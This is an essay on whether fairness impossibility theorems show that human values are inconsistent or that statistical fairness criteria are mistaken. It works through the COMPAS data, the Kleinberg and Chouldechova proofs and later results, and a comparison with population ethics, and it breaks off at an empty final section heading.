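# Do fairness impossibility results show that human values are inconsistent, or that the statistical criteria are wrong?

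## The COMPAS dispute and the two ways to read it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when a predictive algorithm treats people fairly, and especially whether it treats some people worse because of their race, sex or other group membership. Banks use predictive algorithms to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to estimate who will do well in a job, and courts to estimate who will commit another crime. Researchers have proposed many statistical tests for the fairness of these algorithms. Most of the tests sound reasonable on their own, but since 2016 a series of proofs has shown that an algorithm can pass certain combinations of them only in special cases. Some scholars conclude that people want incompatible things from fairness, while others conclude that several of the tests never measured fairness.

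The proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The rating is based on a questionnaire about topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family. None of the questions is about race. Courts across the United States use the ratings in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

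In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The evidence came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the tool mainly in deciding whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, and searched court records to find out who reoffended. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

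COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into a single higher-risk category and compared error rates by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had a low rating, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

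Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures. According to Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the company set out to show that COMPAS had similar predictive power for both races. Three criminal-justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a similar rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They took 5,278 of the same defendants and compared rearrest rates at each rating. Among those rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for a medium rating, and 73 and 75 percent for a high rating. Adding race to a statistical model that already contained the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions of arrest. A score therefore meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race, which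 is the standard educational and psychological testers use to look for bias in prediction.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers. ProPublica reported that Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended at similar rates, 63 and 59 percent. Flores and colleagues reproduced the gap in errors: of the defendants with no new arrest, 42 percent of the Black and 22 percent of the white ones had a medium or high rating. They objected that COMPAS sorts people into three levels of risk and was never meant to give a yes-or-no answer, so they also tried counting only a high rating as a prediction of reoffending. False positives became rarer in both groups, but the ratio between the groups widened, with rates of 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a data-processing error that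 had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36 to 45 percent. The error also affected the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whose position to judge the tool from. Northpointe had defended it as informative and unbiased for its customers, who are mainly judges. ProPublica answered that things look very different "from the perspective of the defendants", particularly those whom the tool wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge knows the rating and wants to know what the defendant will do, so the relevant figure is the fraction of people with that rating who reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway, which is the fraction of non-reoffenders who get one.

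### The criteria, from one table of counts

ProPublica's counts for the defendants with at least two years of records are enough to calculate both.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low rating | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low rating | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

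A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who actually have the predicted trait. Here the trait is reoffending, and the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent for white defendants (966 of 2,454). People with the trait are actual positives, and everyone else is an actual negative.

The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives whom the algorithm predicts to be positive. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45 percent) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23 percent). The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives whom the algorithm predicts to be negative. COMPAS gave a lower-risk rating to 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants who reoffended (28 percent) and 461 of the 966 white defendants who did (48 percent). *Equalized odds* requires both rates to be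 the same in every group, so COMPAS fails it.

*Predictive parity* requires that, among the people the algorithm predicts to be positive, the same share turn out positive in each group (this share is the positive predictive value). Of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher-risk, 1,369 (63 percent) reoffended, as did 505 of the 854 white defendants rated higher-risk (59 percent). These are the two percentages from the dispute, and they are similar enough that COMPAS comes close to satisfying predictive parity.

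The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. It divides the number of people whom an algorithm wrongly predicts to have a trait by the number whom it predicts to have it. ProPublica correctly divides by the number of people who do not have the trait, as does Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. With the encyclopedia's denominator, the Broward figures would be 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, which would reverse the direction of ProPublica's complaint.

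Some algorithms give a *risk score*, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a person has the predicted trait, and the criteria have versions for these scores. *Calibration within groups* requires that in every group, the share of people with score *s* who turn out positive is *s*. If a hundred Black defendants and a hundred white defendants all have a score of 0.3, about thirty in each group should turn out to reoffend. *Balance*, the version of equalized odds for scores, requires that the average score of actual positives be the same in each group, and likewise for actual negatives.

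The table can illustrate both. About 32 percent of the defendants with a low rating reoffended, as did about 62 percent of those with a higher-risk rating, so suppose that the two ratings stand for scores of 0.32 and 0.62. Calibration then holds only roughly, because 35 percent of the Black defendants with a score of 0.32 reoffended, compared with 29 percent of the white defendants with that score. Balance fails as well. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the average score is 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the averages are 0.54 and 0.48.

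All of these are *statistical criteria*. They compare how predictions relate to outcomes across groups and ignore how the algorithm works, which makes them practical for a product like COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. Hedden counts eleven in the literature, most of them relatives of the ones above. Statistical parity, which is less closely related, requires the algorithm to make positive predictions for the same share of each group. COMPAS violated it by giving a higher-risk rating to 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. But few people defend it as a requirement of fairness in prediction, since an algorithm that never made a mistake would violate it wherever base rates differ.

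*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no algorithm can satisfy both calibration within groups and balance. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for predictive parity and equalized odds at about the same time.

Designers of educational and employment tests had met the same conflict in the 1970s, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington compared two rival criteria. The first requires a single line relating test scores to later performance to fit every group. The second requires the ratio of people the test selects to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. Darlington proved that both can hold only if the test predicts perfectly or if group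 membership is uncorrelated with success. Several of those involved in the debate came to think that the criteria encoded different value systems. Research on the criteria largely stopped after 1976 with no agreement on which to use, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) still describes the debate as unresolved.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The proofs are mathematics and contain no premise about what is fair. To get from them to a problem in ethics takes two further claims, and the result is a set of three that cannot all be true:

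1. Each of the criteria is a necessary condition on fairness.
2. Where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no algorithm can meet all the criteria.
3. Even there, a fair algorithm is possible.

Computer scientists often call their criteria "definitions" of fairness. Hedden points out that they are clearly not definitions in the strict sense, and suggests that it is more charitable to treat them as proposed necessary conditions, meaning that violating any one of them always makes an algorithm unfair. If every criterion is necessary and every algorithm must violate at least one, then every algorithm is unfair. But a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary, even if it is a good guide to unfairness in ordinary cases.

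The mathematics is sound, so one response is to deny that a fair algorithm is possible where base rates differ. Hedden collects several statements of this kind, among them the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's that "Race neutrality is not attainable." Raghavan writes that any algorithm "is doomed to violate our intuitive norms." On this view, the criteria express things that people are right to care about, the proofs show that these things conflict, and we can only choose which kind of unfairness to accept. The proofs hold for any way of making predictions, so a judge who assesses defendants without an algorithm cannot meet all the criteria either. Anyone who gives up on fair algorithms for this reason must also give up on fair human prediction.

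The other response is that a fair algorithm is still possible, because not every criterion is necessary for fairness. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) observed in *Fairness in machine learning* that describing a "fairness tradeoff" between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both measures capture something important. He wrote that philosophers had not examined this assumption, and argued that equality of false positive rates is not a measure of fairness. Hedden uses a thought experiment about coin flips to reject every statistical criterion except calibration within groups. Ben Green and Lily Hu object more generally that calling a conflict between statistical criteria an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

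The proofs cannot show which response is right or, if someone wants to drop a criterion, which one to drop. Northpointe's defenders would presumably drop equalized odds, while a reader convinced by ProPublica might drop predictive parity. Either choice restores consistency, and choosing between them requires a moral argument.

### What "conflicting values" can mean

People who blame our values for the clash owe an account of what conflicts with what, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

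A person has *inconsistent values* if she holds moral requirements that nobody could meet together in any possible situation. For example, a parent who thinks that each of his two children must get a larger share than the other has to give up at least one of these requirements. The impossibility theorems do not show that anyone's values are inconsistent in this sense. All the criteria in the proofs can hold at once if base rates are equal and the algorithm treats the groups alike in the relevant respects, or if the algorithm predicts perfectly. Hedden suggests in a footnote that "triviality results" might be a better name than "impossibility results", since the proofs leave these marginal cases open.

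In a *value conflict*, someone holds requirements that could be met together in some situations but not in the one she is in. Suppose a woman has promised to attend a friend's wedding and has also promised to look after her father if he falls ill, and he falls ill on the morning of the wedding. She did nothing wrong in making both promises, and she has reason to regret whichever one she breaks. If equalized odds and predictive parity are both genuine requirements of fairness, the theorems reveal a conflict of this kind, with unequal base rates in place of the illness. The conflict depends on facts that could have been different. Flores and colleagues note that racial differences in rearrest rates reflect the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system. A society that changed either might narrow the difference and so reduce the conflict.

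*Disagreement between people* does not require anyone to hold conflicting values. ProPublica cared about how often the tool wrongly flagged people who stayed out of trouble, and Northpointe cared about how well a rating predicted. Each position is consistent on its own. Raghavan gives the example of affirmative action in higher education, which some people consider the only way to ensure fairness and others consider inherently unfair. Where two camps favour incompatible criteria, the theorems rule out satisfying both, but they give neither camp a reason to think its values are incoherent. A survey in which half the respondents chose equal error rates and half chose equal predictive value would be good evidence of disagreement, but it would not show that any one respondent felt bound by both.

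## What the impossibility theorems prove

The two best-known theorems can be proved in a few lines of school algebra. People on both sides of the COMPAS dispute have read more into the results than the algebra supports, so the proofs are worth going through.

### Calibration against balance

Take one group, and let *p* be its base rate, *x* the average score of its actual negatives and *y* the average score of its actual positives. Suppose the scores are calibrated. The people with any given score then have scores that add up to the number of positives among them, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positives. Dividing by the size of the group gives

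(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

The left side is the group's average score, which combines the negatives (a share 1 − *p* of the group) and the positives (a share *p*). Rearranging the equation gives

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

An imperfect algorithm gives actual positives scores below 1, with an average shortfall of 1 − *y*. Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to its number of actual positives, so the negatives' scores must add up to the positives' total shortfall. There are *p*/(1 − *p*) positives for each negative. This ratio is higher in a group with a higher base rate, so the same average shortfall gives the negatives a higher average score.

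In two hypothetical counties, North and South, 50 and 30 percent of defendants reoffend. If reoffenders average a score of 0.6 in both counties, the equation implies that non-reoffenders average 0.40 in North and 0.17 in South. Balance requires these averages to match. With different base rates, they can match only if *y* is 1, which makes *x* equal to 0. Since scores range from 0 to 1, every reoffender must then score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* presents the same argument as two straight lines, one for each group, that cross only at *x* = 0, *y* = 1.

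The equation also gives the size of the conflict. When *y* is the same in both groups, the ratio between their values of *x* depends only on the base rates. For Broward County's base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the ratio is about 1.6. A more accurate algorithm would narrow the absolute gap by lowering the average score of non-reoffenders in both groups, but the Black average would still be about 1.6 times the white average as long as the algorithm made any errors.

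The proof uses calibration only to establish that a group's average score equals its base rate, so requiring calibration only on average, rather than at every score, does not avoid the contradiction. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) defines calibration within groups as just this equality when it restates the theorem. The proof also makes no assumption about where the data came from, and it holds whether or not the algorithm has access to group membership.

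Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If calibration and balance hold to within a small percentage error, then either the base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. With an error of 1 percent, the bound in their proof is about 0.105, so either the base rates differ by at most 10.5 percentage points or actual positives have an average score of at least 0.895. With an error of 5 percent, the bound rises to 0.32, which rules out nothing for groups with base rates as close as those in Broward, although a direct calculation from the equation above can give a tighter limit.

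Equal base rates remove the contradiction, but scores that meet all the conditions can still be useless if the algorithm has better information about one group than the other. Suppose instead that half the defendants in each county reoffend. North keeps poor records, so every defendant there appears to have a risk of 0.5. South's better records show that half its defendants have a risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The most accurate calibrated scores are therefore 0.5 for everyone in North and 0.9 or 0.1 in South. Reoffenders then average 0.5 in North and 0.82 in South, so balance fails. The only calibrated scores that restore balance give everyone 0.5, which doesn't help a judge tell defendants apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when base rates are equal, any scores that meet all their conditions are less accurate than the best calibrated scores, unless the best ones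 are already balanced.

### Predictive parity against equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, works with yes-or-no predictions. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are actual positives, and the algorithm correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of actual negatives, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

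FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any group and any algorithm that correctly flags at least one person in it. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates can differ only if *p* differs. For example, we can take 300 defendants from each county, with the original base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | North | South |
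|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 105 | 63 |
| All defendants flagged | 175 | 105 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 70 | 42 |
| Defendants who do not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

Flags are equally likely to be correct in both counties, and reoffenders are equally likely to be missed. But defendants who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in North as in South. If an improved algorithm cut North's false positives from 70 to 30 and still caught 105 reoffenders, both error rates would be equal across the counties. However, 78 percent of flags in North would be correct, compared with 60 percent in South, so predictive parity would fail. Changing the cutoff between low and high risk would not help either, because the equation applies at every cutoff.

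Summaries of the theorem often leave out one exception. If the algorithm never flags anyone by mistake, PPV is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, and FNR can be equal at any level. An algorithm that catches 70 percent of reoffenders in each county and flags nobody else satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds, despite different base rates and many missed reoffenders. But its negative predictive value differs between the counties, because 23 percent of the people it leaves unflagged in North would reoffend, compared with 11 percent in South. The exception matters little in practice for predicting crime, where false positives are unavoidable, but it shows that predictive parity is a weaker condition than calibration.

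Chouldechova attributes the error rates that ProPublica found to predictive parity and unequal base rates. The equation supports the slightly weaker claim that *some* imbalance in error rates had to exist. In Broward, base rates alone account for a ratio of 1.6 between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remainder comes from false negatives, since COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders. If it had missed 28 percent of them, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and its predictive values had not changed, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32 percent instead of 23. Predictive parity therefore did not determine how large the gap was or how the errors divided between false positives and false negatives.

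Chouldechova also shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. In her example, a court gives one penalty to everyone rated low-risk and a harsher one to everyone rated high-risk. The average difference in penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the harsher penalty were 100 more days in jail, then at the Broward rates Black non-reoffenders would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than white non-reoffenders.

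### Longer lists of criteria

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, extends the conflict to three families of measures. The first contains the error rates, and the second contains the predictive values for both positive and negative predictions. The third contains only the ratio of people the algorithm flags to people who have the trait. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS rated 114 Black defendants as higher risk for every 100 Black defendants who reoffended, while the corresponding figure for white defendants was 88. When base rates differ and an algorithm produces both false positives and false negatives, groups that are equal on every measure in one family must be unequal on at least one measure in each of the other two. The proof uses only Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability.

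Two groups can still be equal on some measures from every family. In the table, North and South counties have the same false negative rate, positive predictive value and ratio of flags to reoffenders (seven to six). They differ in the false positive rate and in the share of unflagged defendants who reoffend, which is 36 percent in North and 14 percent in South.

Researchers keep proving results of this kind. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), for example, derives limits from the data distribution, the algorithm and the class of models available to it. Smola and Smola's "Pokémon theorem", named after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", shows that the problem extends beyond particular combinations of criteria to any finite list. If two groups' data differ in any way, an algorithm that passes every criterion on the list will still violate some other criterion.

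In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups, and it holds when the averages are equal. Suppose everyone in one group is 35 years old, and the other group is half 25-year-olds and half 45-year-olds. A criterion that compares average age holds, but one that compares the average of age squared fails, because the averages are 1,225 and 1,325. Other pairs of groups also match on age squared and differ only on some more complicated quantity. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. If every criterion on the list holds, then the arrow's own direction is not on the list, and the criterion for that direction fails.

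Smola and Smola also measure how much a checklist of criteria can leave undetected. The most it can miss shrinks as the list grows, provided the criteria are the best available for the data. On the COMPAS data, the amount actually missed was too small to measure with only two criteria.

An infinite checklist can close the gap completely. It can establish that scores have the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, or the same meaning in both groups. The older theorems show that when base rates differ, no score can have any two of these properties unless it is useless or perfect. This conflict can also be quantified. Suppose the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, as in Broward, and an algorithm flags reoffenders 50 percentage points more often than non-reoffenders. The gap between the groups' overall flag rates and the larger of the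 two gaps in their error rates must then add up to at least 6 points (12 percent of 50).

Unlike the older theorems, the Pokémon theorem assumes that every difference between the groups counts as unfairness. Smola and Smola call the largest difference that a checklist leaves undetected "residual unfairness". In the basic version of the theorem, this quantity depends only on the features in the data, so it would be the same for an algorithm that rejected every member of one group as for one that ignored group membership. Smola and Smola conclude that unfairness originates in the data, and stress that the result holds even when base rates are equal.

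But a difference in the data doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Suppose two groups of loan applicants have the same incomes, debts and repayment rates, and differ only in how many of them own a bicycle. A bank that ignores bicycles would still violate one of the theorem's criteria, the one that compares bicycle ownership. Few people would call the bank unfair for that. The theorem applies more plausibly to the scores of people with the same outcome, since a difference there at least concerns how the algorithm rates people who go on to behave alike. But supporters and opponents of balance and equalized odds disagree about whether such a difference is unfair.

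Without the assumption, the Pokémon theorem is still a useful warning to people who audit algorithms, because it shows that passing a checklist of criteria does not certify fairness. This means the criteria are not *sufficient* for fairness, but they conflict with each other only if each is *necessary*. Someone who thinks calibration is the only statistical requirement of fairness can accept the theorem, since she never claimed that calibration was enough. Smola and Smola draw a similar distinction between the insufficiency they prove and the incompatibilities that others proved earlier.

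### Base rates that respond to the algorithm

All these proofs take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty 2026) lets them depend on the algorithm. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and compliance costs some people more than others. An algorithm then receives a noisy signal of what each person did and makes a favourable or an unfavourable decision. If a favourable decision is worth *r*, compliance raises a person's expected benefit by *r* times the resulting increase in her chance of a favourable decision. She complies if her cost is no higher than this expected gain. The base rate of compliance is the share of the group whose costs are at or below the gain, so an institution can change the base rate by changing *r*, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

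This lets the designer work in two steps. She first randomises some decisions until both groups have the same error rates, then sets the stakes separately for each group until both comply at the same rate, which makes their base rates equal. When error rates and base rates are both equal, the predictive values are equal too. Penn and Patty prove that in their model the designer can always do this without discouraging compliance in either group.

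The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different people. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50 percent of an advantaged group and 16 percent of a disadvantaged group would comply without any incentive. The designer brings both groups to 50 percent by attaching a reward to favourable decisions only for the disadvantaged group. Penn and Patty prove that when compliance is harder across the board for one group, only unequal stakes can reconcile the two criteria. In other cases, equal stakes can work. In one example, a reward of the same size for everyone lifts both groups to 84 percent. In another, equal stakes work only if a favourable decision makes people worse off, and compliance falls from 84 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other to 16 percent in both.

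The older theorems remain true, because they make an exception for equal base rates, and the procedure works by making base rates equal. The procedure suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the decision while they are still choosing what to do. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history, which cannot respond to incentives. Pretrial use of COMPAS also fits the model badly, because a defendant's later good conduct cannot improve a rating he has already received.

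If the criteria express genuine values, this supports the view that those values conflict only in some circumstances and are not inconsistent. An institution with enough control over incentives could satisfy both criteria, but it might then have to violate the principle that the same decision should have the same consequences for everyone. That principle is also disputable, since many people consider means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income fair, and both depart from it.

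### What the proofs can establish about values

Each theorem is a conditional statement about equations that holds whatever is being predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women. At least one of three things must be true: the test's estimates are skewed for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex have higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex have higher average scores than carriers of the other. They write that this trade-off follows from the nature of risk estimates and "is not a fact about medicine".

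The theorem also applies to things other than people. Zehlike and colleagues note that its "individuals" could be products or companies. Suppose two factories make bolts, and one has a higher share of defective bolts. An inspection machine with the same predictive value and the same rate of missed defects at both factories will reject a larger share of the good bolts from the worse factory. The algebra is the same as for North and South, but the machine does not wrong the bolts. So the algebra alone cannot make unequal error rates unfair to defendants. The example does not show that unequal error rates are harmless, since a defendant, unlike a bolt, can have a claim against wrongful detention. The proof does not cover that difference. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

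Calling these results "impossibility theorems" suggests that people want something reasonable and cannot have it, while Hedden's alternative, "triviality results", suggests that the conditions are too demanding. Both names fit the same mathematics. Ethics also has impossibility theorems, but their conditions usually begin as moral principles, whereas here the link between each formula and a principle is part of what people dispute.

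A proof can still give someone reason to revise her beliefs if she thought that both criteria were necessary for fairness and that a fair algorithm was possible. Which belief she should give up depends on how confident she was in each. The proof gives her no reason to excuse particular disparities in a real system, as the Broward calculation illustrates. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility "as a cover for obvious injustices".

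Given a moral premise, mathematics can also help eliminate a criterion. Miconi suggests checking whether a perfect predictor would satisfy a proposed measure. Statistical parity fails this check, so anyone who thinks perfect prediction is fair must deny that fairness requires statistical parity. The check does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because a perfect predictor satisfies calibration, predictive parity, balance and equalized odds.

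## The case that the theorems reveal a conflict in our values

An impossibility theorem reveals a conflict in our values only if each of its criteria expresses something people are right to want. Hedden rejects most of the criteria, but he first sets out the moral idea behind each. Two of these ideas explain most of the COMPAS dispute.

### The moral ideas behind the criteria

Calibration and predictive parity rest on the idea that a given score should, as Hedden puts it, have the same evidential value for members of every group. Raghavan calls such predictions "statistically honest" and contrasts them with a score of 15 percent that means a 17 percent risk for white defendants and a 13 percent risk for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with a score of at least 15 percent could then jail a Black defendant and release a white defendant who had a slightly lower score but was more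 likely to reoffend. The Black defendant could rightly complain that the judge had held him to a stricter standard because of his race.

Equalized odds and balance rest on the idea that people who behave alike should, on the whole, fare alike. In the hypothetical North County, a defendant who would not reoffend was more than twice as likely to be flagged as she would have been in South. Her risk is higher in North because more of the other defendants there reoffend, not because of anything she did. If a flag means weeks in jail, their conduct makes her more likely to be jailed. Srebro, one of the computer scientists who proposed equalized odds, describes the disadvantaged group as "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm (quoted in Raghavan).

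Two further arguments for comparing error rates give less support to the view that our values conflict. Srebro and his co-authors point out that a lender who must equalize error rates has a reason to collect better data about the groups it predicts badly. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it would hold even if unequal error rates wronged nobody. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns how to act. She prefers comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. This ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants in ProPublica's data. But Hedden notes that Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as possible evidence of unfairness and does not claim that fairness always requires equal ratios.

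One person can hold both of the main ideas, because both apply the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Two defendants may be alike in what the evidence shows about them, or in what they will later do. Someone who thinks race should make no difference to how a court treats people has reason to want it to make no difference in either comparison. For example, a judge in North might always have insisted that a flag be equally reliable for everyone. If her son, who would never have reoffended, then spends a month in jail because of a mistaken flag, she can keep her old view and still think that his risk of a mistake should not have depended on how other defendants behave.

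Even critics of the criteria acknowledge their appeal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that the usual formal definitions have deep statistical flaws, but they grant that these definitions "have considerable intuitive appeal." They also find it understandable that people see unequal error rates as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or poor training data. This concession is limited, because a sign of a problem need not be a problem in itself.

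### What the pessimists have claimed

Hedden quotes three works as examples of the pessimistic reading, in addition to Mayson's remark that race neutrality is unattainable. Kleinberg and colleagues write that any assignment of risk scores can "be subject to natural criticisms on the grounds of bias." The criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues call the implications of the theorems "huge" and conclude that "complete race or gender neutrality is unachievable." The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson writes, "There is no such thing as an unbiased program."

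These are claims about what predictions can achieve. None of them implies that anyone's values are incoherent, because a person can coherently want something unattainable, as a doctor may want to save every patient. Kleinberg and colleagues claim even less, only that critics will always have something to point to, which leaves open whether the critics are right. Mayson also has a worry that does not depend on the theorems and would remain even if there were only one criterion of fairness. Discriminatory practices have shaped past criminal justice data, so predictions from these data carry the distortion forward.

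Miconi writes that any imperfect, non-trivial predictor must be "unfair" (his quotation marks) under two of three reasonable sets of criteria. Raghavan comes closest to a claim about values, concluding that there are reasonable conditions "on which we broadly agree but cannot achieve under realistic conditions." Even this describes a value conflict rather than inconsistent values, because the obstacle is the circumstances in which we have to act.

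### The comparison with population ethics

A more ambitious argument places the fairness theorems beside a set of older results in population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations that differ in size and welfare. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents several of these results, most of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest involves four conditions that each seem hard to deny. Suppose that an excellent life has a welfare of about 100, while a life with a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 is only just worth living, and compare four worlds:

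1. A million people have a welfare of 100.
2. The same million have a welfare of 101, and there is also a vast number of extra people with a welfare of 1.
3. There are as many people as in World 2, and all of them have a welfare of 2.
4. There are as many people as in World 3, and all of them have a welfare of 3.

World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 is at least as good as World 2 if there are enough extra people, because it is perfectly equal and far more people gain than lose. World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone in it is better off. So World 4 is better than World 1. But the remaining condition is that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives only just worth living, however large. If World 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as World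 4, which contradicts that conclusion.

Eckersley attributes theorems like this to conflicts between our objectives, since we want high total wellbeing, high average wellbeing and as little suffering as possible. He expects similar conflicts wherever people pursue several goods at once, including freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues as early examples. He thinks there are more theorems about wellbeing only because researchers have modelled it mathematically for more than a century.

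He concludes that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, should not have a single utility function, meaning a rule that ranks all outcomes from best to worst. Learning the function from human supervisors' choices would not help, because those choices would contain the same conflict. A fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing would not help either, because a rate that looks sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant in a much larger one. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the moral conclusions while people still disagree about them.

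Eckersley proposes that such systems should be uncertain about their objectives. They could leave some comparisons open. In a cycle like the one above, they must leave at least two open, because the other three would settle a single open one. They could instead give each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one condition has a 25 percent or greater chance of violation. For a cycle of *n* steps, at least one condition has a chance of 1/*n* or greater.

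The two ways of being uncertain describe different situations. Eckersley writes that a person who cannot choose may be torn between objectives that do not trade off against each other, and leaving some comparisons open can represent this. Probabilities fit someone who thinks there is a correct ranking but does not know what it is. Only the first person has conflicting values, because someone who is 60 percent confident that fairness requires calibration and 40 percent confident that it requires balance instead is just unsure which of two consistent views is true.

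The step from population ethics to fairness is the weakest part of the argument. Eckersley devotes one sentence to the fairness theorems. Unlike Arrhenius's conditions, which rule out any complete ranking of populations, calibration and balance allow a complete ranking of algorithms. A designer could measure how far each algorithm departs from each criterion, add the two numbers and rank the algorithms by the total. No algorithm would fully meet both criteria if base rates differed and prediction was imperfect, but the ranking would contain no cycle. The fairness theorems therefore give no reason on their own to avoid a single utility function.

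A defender of Eckersley could reply that there is no right way to weigh the two departures against each other. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this using the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Chang's test is to improve one option slightly. If apple pie and lemon sorbet were equally tasty, adding cream to the pie would make it the better choice for someone who likes cream. If she still finds the choice hard, the two were never equal. Goodman claims that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one and cannot leave the choice to an AI system.

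But Goodman applies the test to desserts, not to fairness criteria. He infers that the criteria are on a par from the proof that they are incompatible. This does not follow, because one of two incompatible options is often clearly better. He also misdescribes balance as a comparison between the people an algorithm recommends, when it is a comparison between those who turn out to be good candidates.

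### Are the values inconsistent?

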